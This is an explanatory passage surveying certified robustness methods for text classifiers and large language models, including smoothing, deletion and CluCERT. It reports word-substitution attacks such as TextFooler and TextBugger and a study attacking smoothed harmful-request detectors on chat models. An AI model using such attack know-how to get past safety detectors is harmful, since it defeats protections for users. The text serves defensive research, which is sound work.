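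Voting also makes smoothed classifiers look stronger under attack than they are. Zeng and colleagues used TextFooler to attack a smoothed BERT on AG News, with only 5% of words masked, a rate that certifies almost nothing. The model's accuracy under attack was 13.2% when they averaged its scores over the masked copies, and 68.6% when they counted votes. At low masking rates, changing one word hardly changes the vote, so TextFooler has nothing to guide its search. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging scores when testing a defence.

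*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that a model trained on random masks resisted attacks best when it used a single masked copy of the input per prediction, and became more vulnerable as the number of copies rose. The paper concludes that most of the model's apparent robustness came from confusing the attack.

### SelfDenoise

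Masking works best with a model trained on masked text, but users cannot retrain a model they can reach only through its developer's servers. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with SelfDenoise, a method in which the same language model fills the gaps in each masked copy and then classifies the completed sentence. One example in the prompt takes a film-review fragment that still contains "reassembled from", "cutting-room" and "daytime" and completes it as a sentence about a soap opera.

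The proof still applies because the model fills the gaps using only the kept words. The filling and classifying steps together form one classifier of masked copies, so identical copies still get the same vote. If the model also used the hidden words to fill the gaps, an attacker's changes could affect every copy.

The experiments used Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of Llama, on 100 test texts each from SST-2 and AG News. Each certificate used 500 votes, which took up to 1,000 model runs when the model also filled gaps. The paper gives certified accuracy only as curves. When 5% of the words could change, or one word in a 20-word text, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News, apparently in relative terms like the paper's other improvements. With 100 texts, certified accuracy can easily be off by several points.

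The improvement on AG News came entirely from deleting the masks, not from filling them in. SelfDenoise deletes the masks when 70% or more of the words are masked, because too little remains to reconstruct the sentence, and the AG News result used a masking rate of 80%. RanMASK was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because Alpaca was not trained on masked text and a long run of mask markers may well have worsened its predictions.

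Zhang and colleagues also chose the best masking rate separately for each number of changed words, so no single classifier achieves all the points on a curve. They report a clean accuracy of 90.0% on SST-2, compared with 89.0% for Alpaca alone, but that result used a masking rate of only 5%. Their certification procedure is otherwise the same as RanMASK's and also substitutes p for β, so these certificates have the same weakness.

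### SAFER

Masking protects against every possible replacement word, which is more than a defence against synonyms needs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies only against listed synonyms, which lets it cover changes to every word in the text at once.

Their random copies contain no masks. Each word gives way to a random member of its sampling set, which holds up to 100 related words. If "great" and "superb" have the same sampling set, an attacker who swaps one for the other has no effect on the random copies. If the two sets share 95 of their 100 words, the swap can affect at most 5% of the copies. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the sampling set of word i and that of any of its synonyms. No vote share can then move by more than

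D = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The top label may lose D while the runner-up gains D, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2D. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 random copies per text and 99% confidence, which adds about 0.05 to the required lead when there are two labels.

Small differences between sampling sets add up quickly. If every overlap is 0.95, a ten-word tweet has D = 0.40 and needs a lead of more than 0.80. A 200-word review with the same overlaps has D above 0.9999, so no lead is large enough to certify it. Certificates for long reviews therefore depend on most overlaps being exactly 1.

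The design of the sampling sets makes this possible. Ye and colleagues link words into chains of synonyms, and if a chain has no more than 100 words, every word in it gets the whole chain as its sampling set. The vote is then the same whichever of those words appears in the input. Jia and colleagues found that such chains can join "good" to "bad", but *SAFER* mostly avoids this by limiting each word's sampling set to the 100 nearest words in its chain.

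The limit has a large effect on the results. The table shows a small convolutional network on IMDB film reviews.

| Largest sampling set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

If the sets are small, those of two synonyms overlap too little to prove stability. If they are very large, the random words destroy the meaning, and the vote, though stable, is often wrong.

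Jia and colleagues' interval method certified 79.7% of the reviews with the same synonym lists, only slightly less than smoothing did with this network. But smoothing also works with larger models. Ye and colleagues used it to certify 87.35% of 1,250 reviews with BERT. Without smoothing, BERT's accuracy was 91% on unaltered reviews but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack.

On Amazon reviews with five ratings, smoothing certified 24.9% of the reviews and Jia and colleagues' method certified 14.0%. If the ratings were equally common, a classifier that always gave the same one would be right 20% of the time, so neither result is of much practical use.

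A typo, or a synonym missing from the list, falls outside these guarantees. Zeng and colleagues developed RanMASK to avoid assuming that defenders know which synonyms an attacker will use, which they call unrealistic. On IMDB, *SAFER* uses the list and can certify most reviews even when every word changes, while certificates against arbitrary replacement, which need no list, cover changes to only a few words.

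### Deleting words

Typing errors often add or remove a space, which changes the number of words. A masking certificate doesn't cover such errors, because masked copies of two texts with different lengths never match. *CERT-ED* points out that inserting even one word voids any certificate of this kind.

Deletion smoothing covers insertions and deletions by removing words completely instead of leaving markers. Each word is deleted independently with a fixed probability, the deletion rate. Suppose someone inserts "really" into a tweet and the deletion rate is 90%. "Really" is deleted from 90% of the random copies, and those copies are distributed exactly like random copies of the original tweet. The insertion can therefore affect only the other 10% of the votes. The same reasoning works in reverse when someone removes a word. A replaced word counts as one edit, since deleting the word at that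 position from both texts makes them match.

*CERT-ED* derives a simple formula for the number of edits a vote can withstand. If the winner leads the runner-up by a given share of the votes, then

certified radius = log(1 − lead / 2) / log(deletion rate), rounded down

At a deletion rate of 90%, a vote of 0.95 to 0.05 gives a radius of 5, and a vote of 0.75 to 0.25 gives a radius of 2. The 20-word tweet had the same radii when masking left two of its words, so in this case protecting against insertions and deletions does not reduce the radius.

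The formula also limits how many edits can be certified. At a deletion rate of 90%, the limit is six, even if the vote is unanimous. *CERT-ED*'s median radius on spam e-mails was already 6, so a larger median would have required a higher deletion rate. But a rate that works for a 1,000-word message would leave a short one almost empty.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with the length n of the text:

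deletion rate = the larger of r and 1 − k / n

Here r is the minimum deletion rate, and k is the average number of words that remain in a long text. For IMDB reviews, r is 90% and k is 23. A review of average length, 231 words, then loses about 90% of its words, and one with 1,000 words loses 97.7%, so both keep about 23.

The variable rate complicates the proof, because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. The method therefore considers every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to a given number of edits. For each combination, it calculates the winner's lowest possible share and the runner-up's highest possible share, without running the model again.

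The table compares four methods using RoBERTa. Each uses 1,000 votes to classify a text and 4,000 to certify it, at 95% confidence. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then the mean certified radius in words. AdaptDel+ is a variant that uses trial runs to choose how many words to keep for each range of text lengths.

| Texts | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
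| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 57.2%, 0.61 | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2.33 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam e-mails | 98.0% | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9%, 4.83 | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

RanMASK's radii count only replaced words, so a radius of the same size is a weaker guarantee. The variable deletion rate helped most with spam and unreliable news, where clues to the label are spread through the whole text, and less with sentiment. On IMDB, *CERT-ED* had a median radius of 2, so its certified accuracy at two edits was at least 50%. AdaptDel's median also appears to be 2, judging by the number of texts its certificates cover, which suggests that its higher mean comes from the longer reviews. When Huang and colleagues raised the minimum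 deletion rate on IMDB from 50% to 95%, the mean radius grew from 0.34 to 4.26, but clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.3%.

*AdaptDel* reports that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier methods did. Increasing the certified radius by only five or six edits is enough to produce this gain. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, a 230-word text has more than ten million single-word replacements, so each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by millions, almost all of them nonsense.

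These experiments counted edits in whole words, so a misspelled word uses up one edit, while a stray space that splits a word in two uses up two, because it changes one word and inserts another. The average IMDB certificate therefore covers two or three ordinary typos in a review of more than 200 words. *CERT-ED* notes that the method can also count edits in characters, by deleting random characters instead of words, but few classifiers could correctly classify a review with nine tenths of its letters deleted.

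### Estimating the flip rate instead

A user who wants to know about the original model, and cannot afford to replace it with a vote, can settle for an estimate of how often random changes cause a flip. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, adapt a method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) for this purpose. It needs no access to the model's weights, but it does need the model's confidence scores as well as its labels. The method has four steps:

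1. Make up to 1,000 altered versions of a sentence by replacing randomly chosen words with close neighbours in a space of word vectors.
2. Record the model's score for its second choice of label on each version.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation that may make them do so.
4. Use the fitted distribution to estimate how often the second choice would overtake the first.

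The fitted curve lets RoMA estimate the frequency of flips too rare to appear in the sample, but only if the curve has the right shape. In tests on networks small enough to calculate the exact values, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point.

Levy and colleagues tested two versions of one BERT sentiment classifier, saved at different points in training, on 1,821 sentences from SST-2. When they replaced words with close neighbours in word-vector space, the two versions kept the correct label on 97.2% and 96.6% of the altered sentences. The scores followed a normal distribution for only 82% and 75% of the sentences. Some of the label changes may have been correct, because ordinary word vectors often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together.

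Smoothing and RoMA both sample random changes to the input, but only smoothing leads to a guarantee. A smoothed classifier uses the average of the model's answers over those changes as its prediction, so an attacker has to move that average, and the proof limits how far a few changed words can move it. RoMA also measures an average, but the model it tests still answers each text individually, so an attacker needs to find only one version of the text that changes the answer.

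For typos, the scores failed the test of normality even after the transformation. Levy and colleagues considered only single replaced letters, so they could run the classifiers on every possible version. The classifiers kept the correct label on 94.6% and 93.8% of the versions, close to the estimates of 94.4% and 93.9% from a sample of 500 sentences. The exhaustive run could also have given the true robust accuracy for one replaced letter, but the paper reports only the average, from which robust accuracy cannot be calculated.

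## How far apart are certified and empirical robustness for large language models?

Published results don't give a reliable estimate of the gap. The average certificate for a large language model covers between one and four changed words, and between 50% and 70% of smoothed predictions stay correct under attack. But the two kinds of figure usually come from different models, settings or sets of permitted changes. Some certificates also rest on assumptions that an attacker can break. CluCERT, one of the newest methods, has both problems.

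### How CluCERT produces a certificate

Wang and colleagues published CluCERT in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. Like RanMASK and SelfDenoise, it takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a text, and it works with models that outsiders can reach only by sending them prompts. It has five steps:

1. Trim the text. A language model rates the importance of each word in answer to several differently worded prompts, and the method keeps a fixed number of the highest-rated words.
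2. Keep a random selection of the remaining words and replace each of the others with a synonym, mostly from the WordNet dictionary. Repeat this to make 1,000 copies.
3. Convert each copy to a vector, group similar copies into clusters, and discard all but the largest cluster.
4. Have the language model label the copies that are left, and return the label with the most votes.
5. Calculate 95% confidence limits on the vote shares, and find the largest number of changed words for which

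lower limit for the winner − upper limit for the runner-up > 2γD

As before, D is the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word. The new factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to reflect how often a changed word in a copy changes that copy's label. A smaller γ gives a larger certified radius.

Synonyms keep the copies readable and can be looked up without calling the language model. Clustering is meant to remove copies in which a poor synonym has distorted the meaning.

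### Reported radii and attack results

Wang and colleagues calculated certified radii for ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words. All four methods used trimmed texts.

| Method | SST-2 film reviews | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
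| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The radii vary widely within each dataset. On SST-2 the standard deviation is as large as the average, which means many sentences must have a radius of 0 or 1.

For the attacks, Wang and colleagues switched to Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model. On SST-2, TextBugger succeeded against CluCERT 41.3% of the time and DeepWordBug 31.2%, compared with 44.6% and 35.7% against SelfDenoise. On AG News, TextBugger succeeded against CluCERT 29.8% of the time and DeepWordBug 26.9%. If these rates are shares of the initially correct predictions, CluCERT's accuracy under TextBugger and DeepWordBug was 53% and 63% on SST-2, and 59% and 62% on AG News.

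The two sets of results cannot be subtracted from each other because they describe different language models, and one is a number of words while the other is a share of texts. Even with a single model, the comparison would need attacks that change no more words than the certificate covers. TextBugger can also insert spaces, which these certificates do not cover.

### Does the proof cover the method?

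The proof in the paper's appendix starts from the same claim as the proof for masking, that changes to the words hidden in a copy cannot affect that copy. Wang and colleagues assume that the gaps are filled deterministically once the hidden positions are fixed. This assumption is enough to support the claim if the filler uses only the visible words, as in SelfDenoise.

Looking up a synonym, however, requires the hidden word. Suppose a tweet reads "good crew" and the method hides "good". The copy might become "fine crew", but if an attacker has changed "good" to "bad", it might become "poor crew". The two copies differ even though the changed word was hidden, and a deterministic rule doesn't prevent this. The attacker can therefore influence every copy, not just the share D that the proof allows for.

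This step also accounts for most of CluCERT's advantage over SelfDenoise. On SST-2, CluCERT without clustering raised the average radius by 0.13 words, and clustering added another 0.07. Synonyms probably make the vote more unanimous because they preserve the meaning of the hidden words in the copies, but they also preserve the meaning of an attacker's words. The argument would work for attackers who use only synonyms if every word shared one list of replacements with its synonyms, as many words do in *SAFER*.

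The factor γ has a separate problem. The appendix defines it as the highest probability that the label differs, taken over all texts, permitted changes and choices of visible words. For a deterministic model, the probability for any particular text, change and choice is either 0 or 1, so a single flip makes γ equal to 1.

The calculation uses a smaller value, the winning label's share of the vote. Wang and colleagues justify this by explicitly assuming that a copy's label is approximately independent of whether the copy shows a changed word, and they call the result "a practical certificate under the independence assumption". As with RanMASK, the assumption is reasonable for a word chosen at random but not for one that an attacker picks.

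The vote share alone cannot justify a smaller γ. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that, for any vote share, there is a possible model that loses as many votes as the strict bound allows. A better guarantee needs more information about the model, such as a limit on its sensitivity.

Clustering can make the certificate wrong even if γ is 1. Suppose the largest cluster contains 600 of the 1,000 copies, and 570 of those, or 95%, are positive. If D is 0.30, the calculation leaves "positive" with at least 65% and certifies the label. But 300 of the original 1,000 copies may show the changed word, and all 300 may be in the cluster. If they switch from "positive" to "negative" and stay in the cluster, "positive" has only 270 of 600 votes, or 45%, and the label flips.

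The confidence limits are also not justified. The Clopper–Pearson method requires independent votes from one fixed distribution, but CluCERT uses the copies to decide which cluster is largest, so whether one copy counts depends on the others. Changing the text can also change which cluster is largest. A filter would fit the proof if it judged each copy separately, using only its visible words, and if discarded copies still counted in the total.

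Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that clustering always enlarges the radius. It assumes that clustering raises the winner's share, which is plausible, but its formula rounds the radius down to a whole number of words. For a 20-word text with six words kept and γ equal to 1, raising the share by one percentage point can therefore leave the radius unchanged.

Finally, the radius applies to the trimmed text, while an attacker changes the full text. Changing one word can alter the importance ratings and so which words survive trimming. If the third word drops out and the fifteenth comes in, every surviving word between them moves up one place. The trimmed texts may then differ at many positions, although the full texts differ at only one. Wang and colleagues state that the radius refers to the trimmed text and present this as a way to focus on the text's core meaning. Trimming can help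 a user when it removes the words the attacker changed. But to extend the guarantee to the full text, they would have to prove that changing d words never changes more than d positions after trimming, which is true of a rule such as "keep the first ten words".

CluCERT's radii are therefore better understood as measuring how consistently ChatGPT-3.5 labels texts when random words are replaced with synonyms. They may well rank models or methods sensibly, but they do not guarantee that an attack within the radius will fail.

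### Both measures on one model

*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the SelfDenoise work, comes closer to a proper comparison because it measured both certified and empirical robustness on Alpaca. Under the TextBugger attack, the smoothed model classified 55.5% of SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 45.0% for Alpaca alone. Under DeepWordBug, the figures were 64.5% and 52.0%. On AG News, the smoothed model classified 66.0% of stories correctly under TextBugger and 70.0% under DeepWordBug.

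But Ji and colleagues masked 5% of the words when they ran the attacks, and between 10% and 90% when they calculated certificates. With 5% masked, a single changed word is visible in 95% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote could not certify a prediction against one changed word. The version they attacked therefore has a certified accuracy of zero for one-word changes, and they did not attack the heavily masked versions that can be certified.

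Part of their certified curve for SST-2 also measures little robustness. For changes of up to 4% of the words, they masked at most 30% of the words, which is too little to certify even one changed word. These points mostly show accuracy on unchanged sentences, because 4% of a 20-word sentence is less than one word.

*CERT-ED* offers a better-matched comparison, though it uses RoBERTa, which is far smaller than current language models. The smoothed classifier in the table deletes 90% of the words in each copy, both for certification and under attack. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier without voting.

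| Texts | Median certified radius | Clean accuracy | Under DeepWordBug | Under TextFooler | Without voting, under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 3 | 92.0% | 56.9% | 56.1% | 22.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 87.9% | 49.9% | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| Spam e-mails | 6 | 97.2% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 36.2% |
| Unreliable news | 6 | 99.3% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 64.6% |

On IMDB, certificates cover at least half the reviews against any two edits. The attacks could change more than two words, so their results don't set an upper limit on robustness to two edits. The only upper limit is the clean accuracy of 88%, so true robust accuracy at two edits is between 50% and 88%. An attack restricted to two edits would narrow that range.

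Time limits inflate some of the accuracies measured under attack. On a dataset of satirical news, every run of the Clare attack against the smoothed classifier timed out, so the classifier's accuracy under attack was 93.2%, the same as its clean accuracy.

RanMASK's published radii seem to be one word too high. *CERT-ED* repeated the AG News test with 80%, 90% and 95% of words masked and found median radii of 2, 4 and 4, while the original paper reported 3, 5 and 5. The original also gives a median radius of 1 with 40% masked. At that rate, a changed word is visible in 60% of copies, so changing one word could reduce even a unanimous vote to 40%, and the radius should be 0. *MaskPure* reports a median of 1 with 10% masked, which its formula cannot produce either.

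Chen and colleagues built a smoothed detector of harmful requests on a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its certificates covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens. They used the strict bound, so these certificates do not depend on an assumption like CluCERT's.

### What creates the gap

Some of the gap arises because attacks miss input changes that flip the prediction, and voting makes them miss more. Chen and colleagues attacked three chat models protected by various defences. Defences without randomness kept almost none of their protection, while randomized ones held on 62% to 88% of requests. Chen and colleagues do not believe the randomized defences' results, because the attacker could add 20 tokens. That is enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so a detector can hardly be expected to give the same answer to both. They conclude that the attacks missed many changes that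 would have succeeded.

The proofs are also pessimistic. A strict proof from votes assumes that every copy showing a changed word switches to another label, but hardly any copy will switch if the attacker replaces "the" with "a". Interval proofs are pessimistic because their ranges are wider than necessary.

A third part of the difference arises because the certificate covers the smoothed model's vote rather than the original model, regardless of how good the attacks or proofs are. Alpaca's 45.0% under TextBugger therefore has no certified counterpart. Voting also changes which ordinary inputs the system gets right. Zhou and colleagues point out that a smoothed model can perform only as well as the original does on altered text.

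The remaining cause of the gap is that tests and proofs cover different changes. Attackers usually try to preserve the meaning of the input, while most voting-based certificates cover any change to a limited number of words, regardless of meaning. Better attacks and tighter proofs would not remove this difference.

### Counting words and preserving meaning

A radius of one word covers every possible single-word replacement, including "bad" for "good". A classifier that correctly labels both "the crew was good" and "the crew was bad" must change its answer between them, so its radius on the first tweet is 0. More generally, if replacing k words can reverse the sentiment for a human reader, no classifier that is right on both texts can have a radius above k − 1. The sentiment of a short text often depends on one or two words, so a correct classifier must have a small radius on many short texts,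 and a large certified radius on one of these would mean that the classifier gets either the text or an altered version wrong.

*CERT-ED* describes this as a limitation of its certificates. Some of the difference between its median radii on film reviews and on unreliable news therefore comes from the tasks, and no improvement in the method would remove that part.

Mathematics problems show the conflict most clearly. If Ana buys three tickets at $5 each, she pays $15, and if "three" becomes "four", she pays $20. A system that solves both problems has a radius of 0, because changing one word changes its answer. CluCERT's average radius on GSM8K is 1.16 words, although the answers to these problems generally depend on their numbers. If a radius of 1 covered every one-word replacement, the system would still answer $15 for four tickets. Synonym substitution rarely tests such changes, because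 "three" has no useful synonym. At best, the GSM8K radii describe substitutions that preserve the meaning.

Certificates limited to listed synonyms avoid the problem and can cover changes throughout a text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB for a method that limits a network's sensitivity. This figure needs some caution, because the paper uses the same term for accuracy under an attack. It does not conflict with *CERT-ED*'s median radius of 2 on the same dataset, because it measures the share of reviews classified correctly under word substitution, while the radius is a number of arbitrary edits.

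Nearly all of these certificates fail to cover free paraphrase. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, note that a classifier may be stable when "the movie was good" becomes "the film was nice" and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which shares no words with the original and has a different length. They argue that research has concentrated on swapping symbols, and that a robust model should also handle grammar and tone.

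To test this, they trained small networks with interval bounds and gave them sentences containing negation (such as "It is false that this movie is good"), mixed sentiment or sarcasm. The simplest networks, which were fully connected, labelled 40% of the negated sentences correctly with ordinary training and 39% or 42% with bounds, depending on the size of the bounds. On mixed sentiment, training with bounds lowered accuracy from 47% to below 30%. It raised the accuracy of convolutional networks on negation from 38% to as much as 50%, which is no better than guessing between two labels. BERT, trained without bounds, scored 79% on negation and 70% on mixed sentiment.

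The experiment is weaker evidence against synonym training than it first appears, because La Malfa and Kwiatkowska let each coordinate of a word's vector move by at most 0.01, in a space about 3.17 across. A box that small may contain no synonyms, so these networks did not get the training that Jia and colleagues used. The tests also measured whether networks handle difficult sentences correctly, not whether their answers change when a sentence is reworded. The narrower point still holds, since a proof about word replacement gives no protection when the grammar changes. Extensive training on ordinary text seems to help more with negation than interval bounds do.

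### Cost and use

CluCERT calls the language model several times to rate the words for trimming, then has it label every copy that remains after clustering. Wang and colleagues report that producing and processing the copies took about a seventh as long as in SelfDenoise, mainly because CluCERT takes new words from a dictionary instead of the language model. Testing 2,000 texts from each dataset could still take up to two million labelling calls per dataset.

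Attacking a smoothed classifier can take more computation than certifying it. On AG News, the Clare attack made an average of 8,891 queries per text against *CERT-ED*'s classifier, which ran the model on 100 copies of the input to answer each query. That comes to about 890,000 model runs per text, nearly 180 times the 5,000 needed for a prediction and its certificate.

A small radius sometimes needs far fewer than thousands of votes. Suppose the model sees two words at a time from a 20-word text, and all the votes agree. Ten votes put the winner's true share above 0.74 with 95% confidence, which is enough for a strict radius of 2. A hundred votes give a radius of 5, and a thousand votes don't increase it. Such agreement is plausible for spam detection but not for most sentiment classification. The user also has to set the number of votes in advance and choose the winning label from a separate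 sample.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, recommend reserving certification for safety-critical and security-critical uses because it is resource-intensive, and suggest less demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere. A valid certificate covering changes to one or two words is most useful where something else limits the number of changes. For example, a customer typing a 20-word complaint may misspell one or two words, and a certified radius of two words covers any such misspellings that don't add or remove spaces. An attacker may control only one word of a message, such as the username in a fixed template.

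Certificates also apply to individual texts, so an operator can use them to decide which predictions to trust. An airline could let software route complaints with certified labels and send the rest to staff, though some certified labels would still be wrong. A trading firm would gain much less from a radius of 2, since anyone who writes a misleading tweet can choose all of its words.
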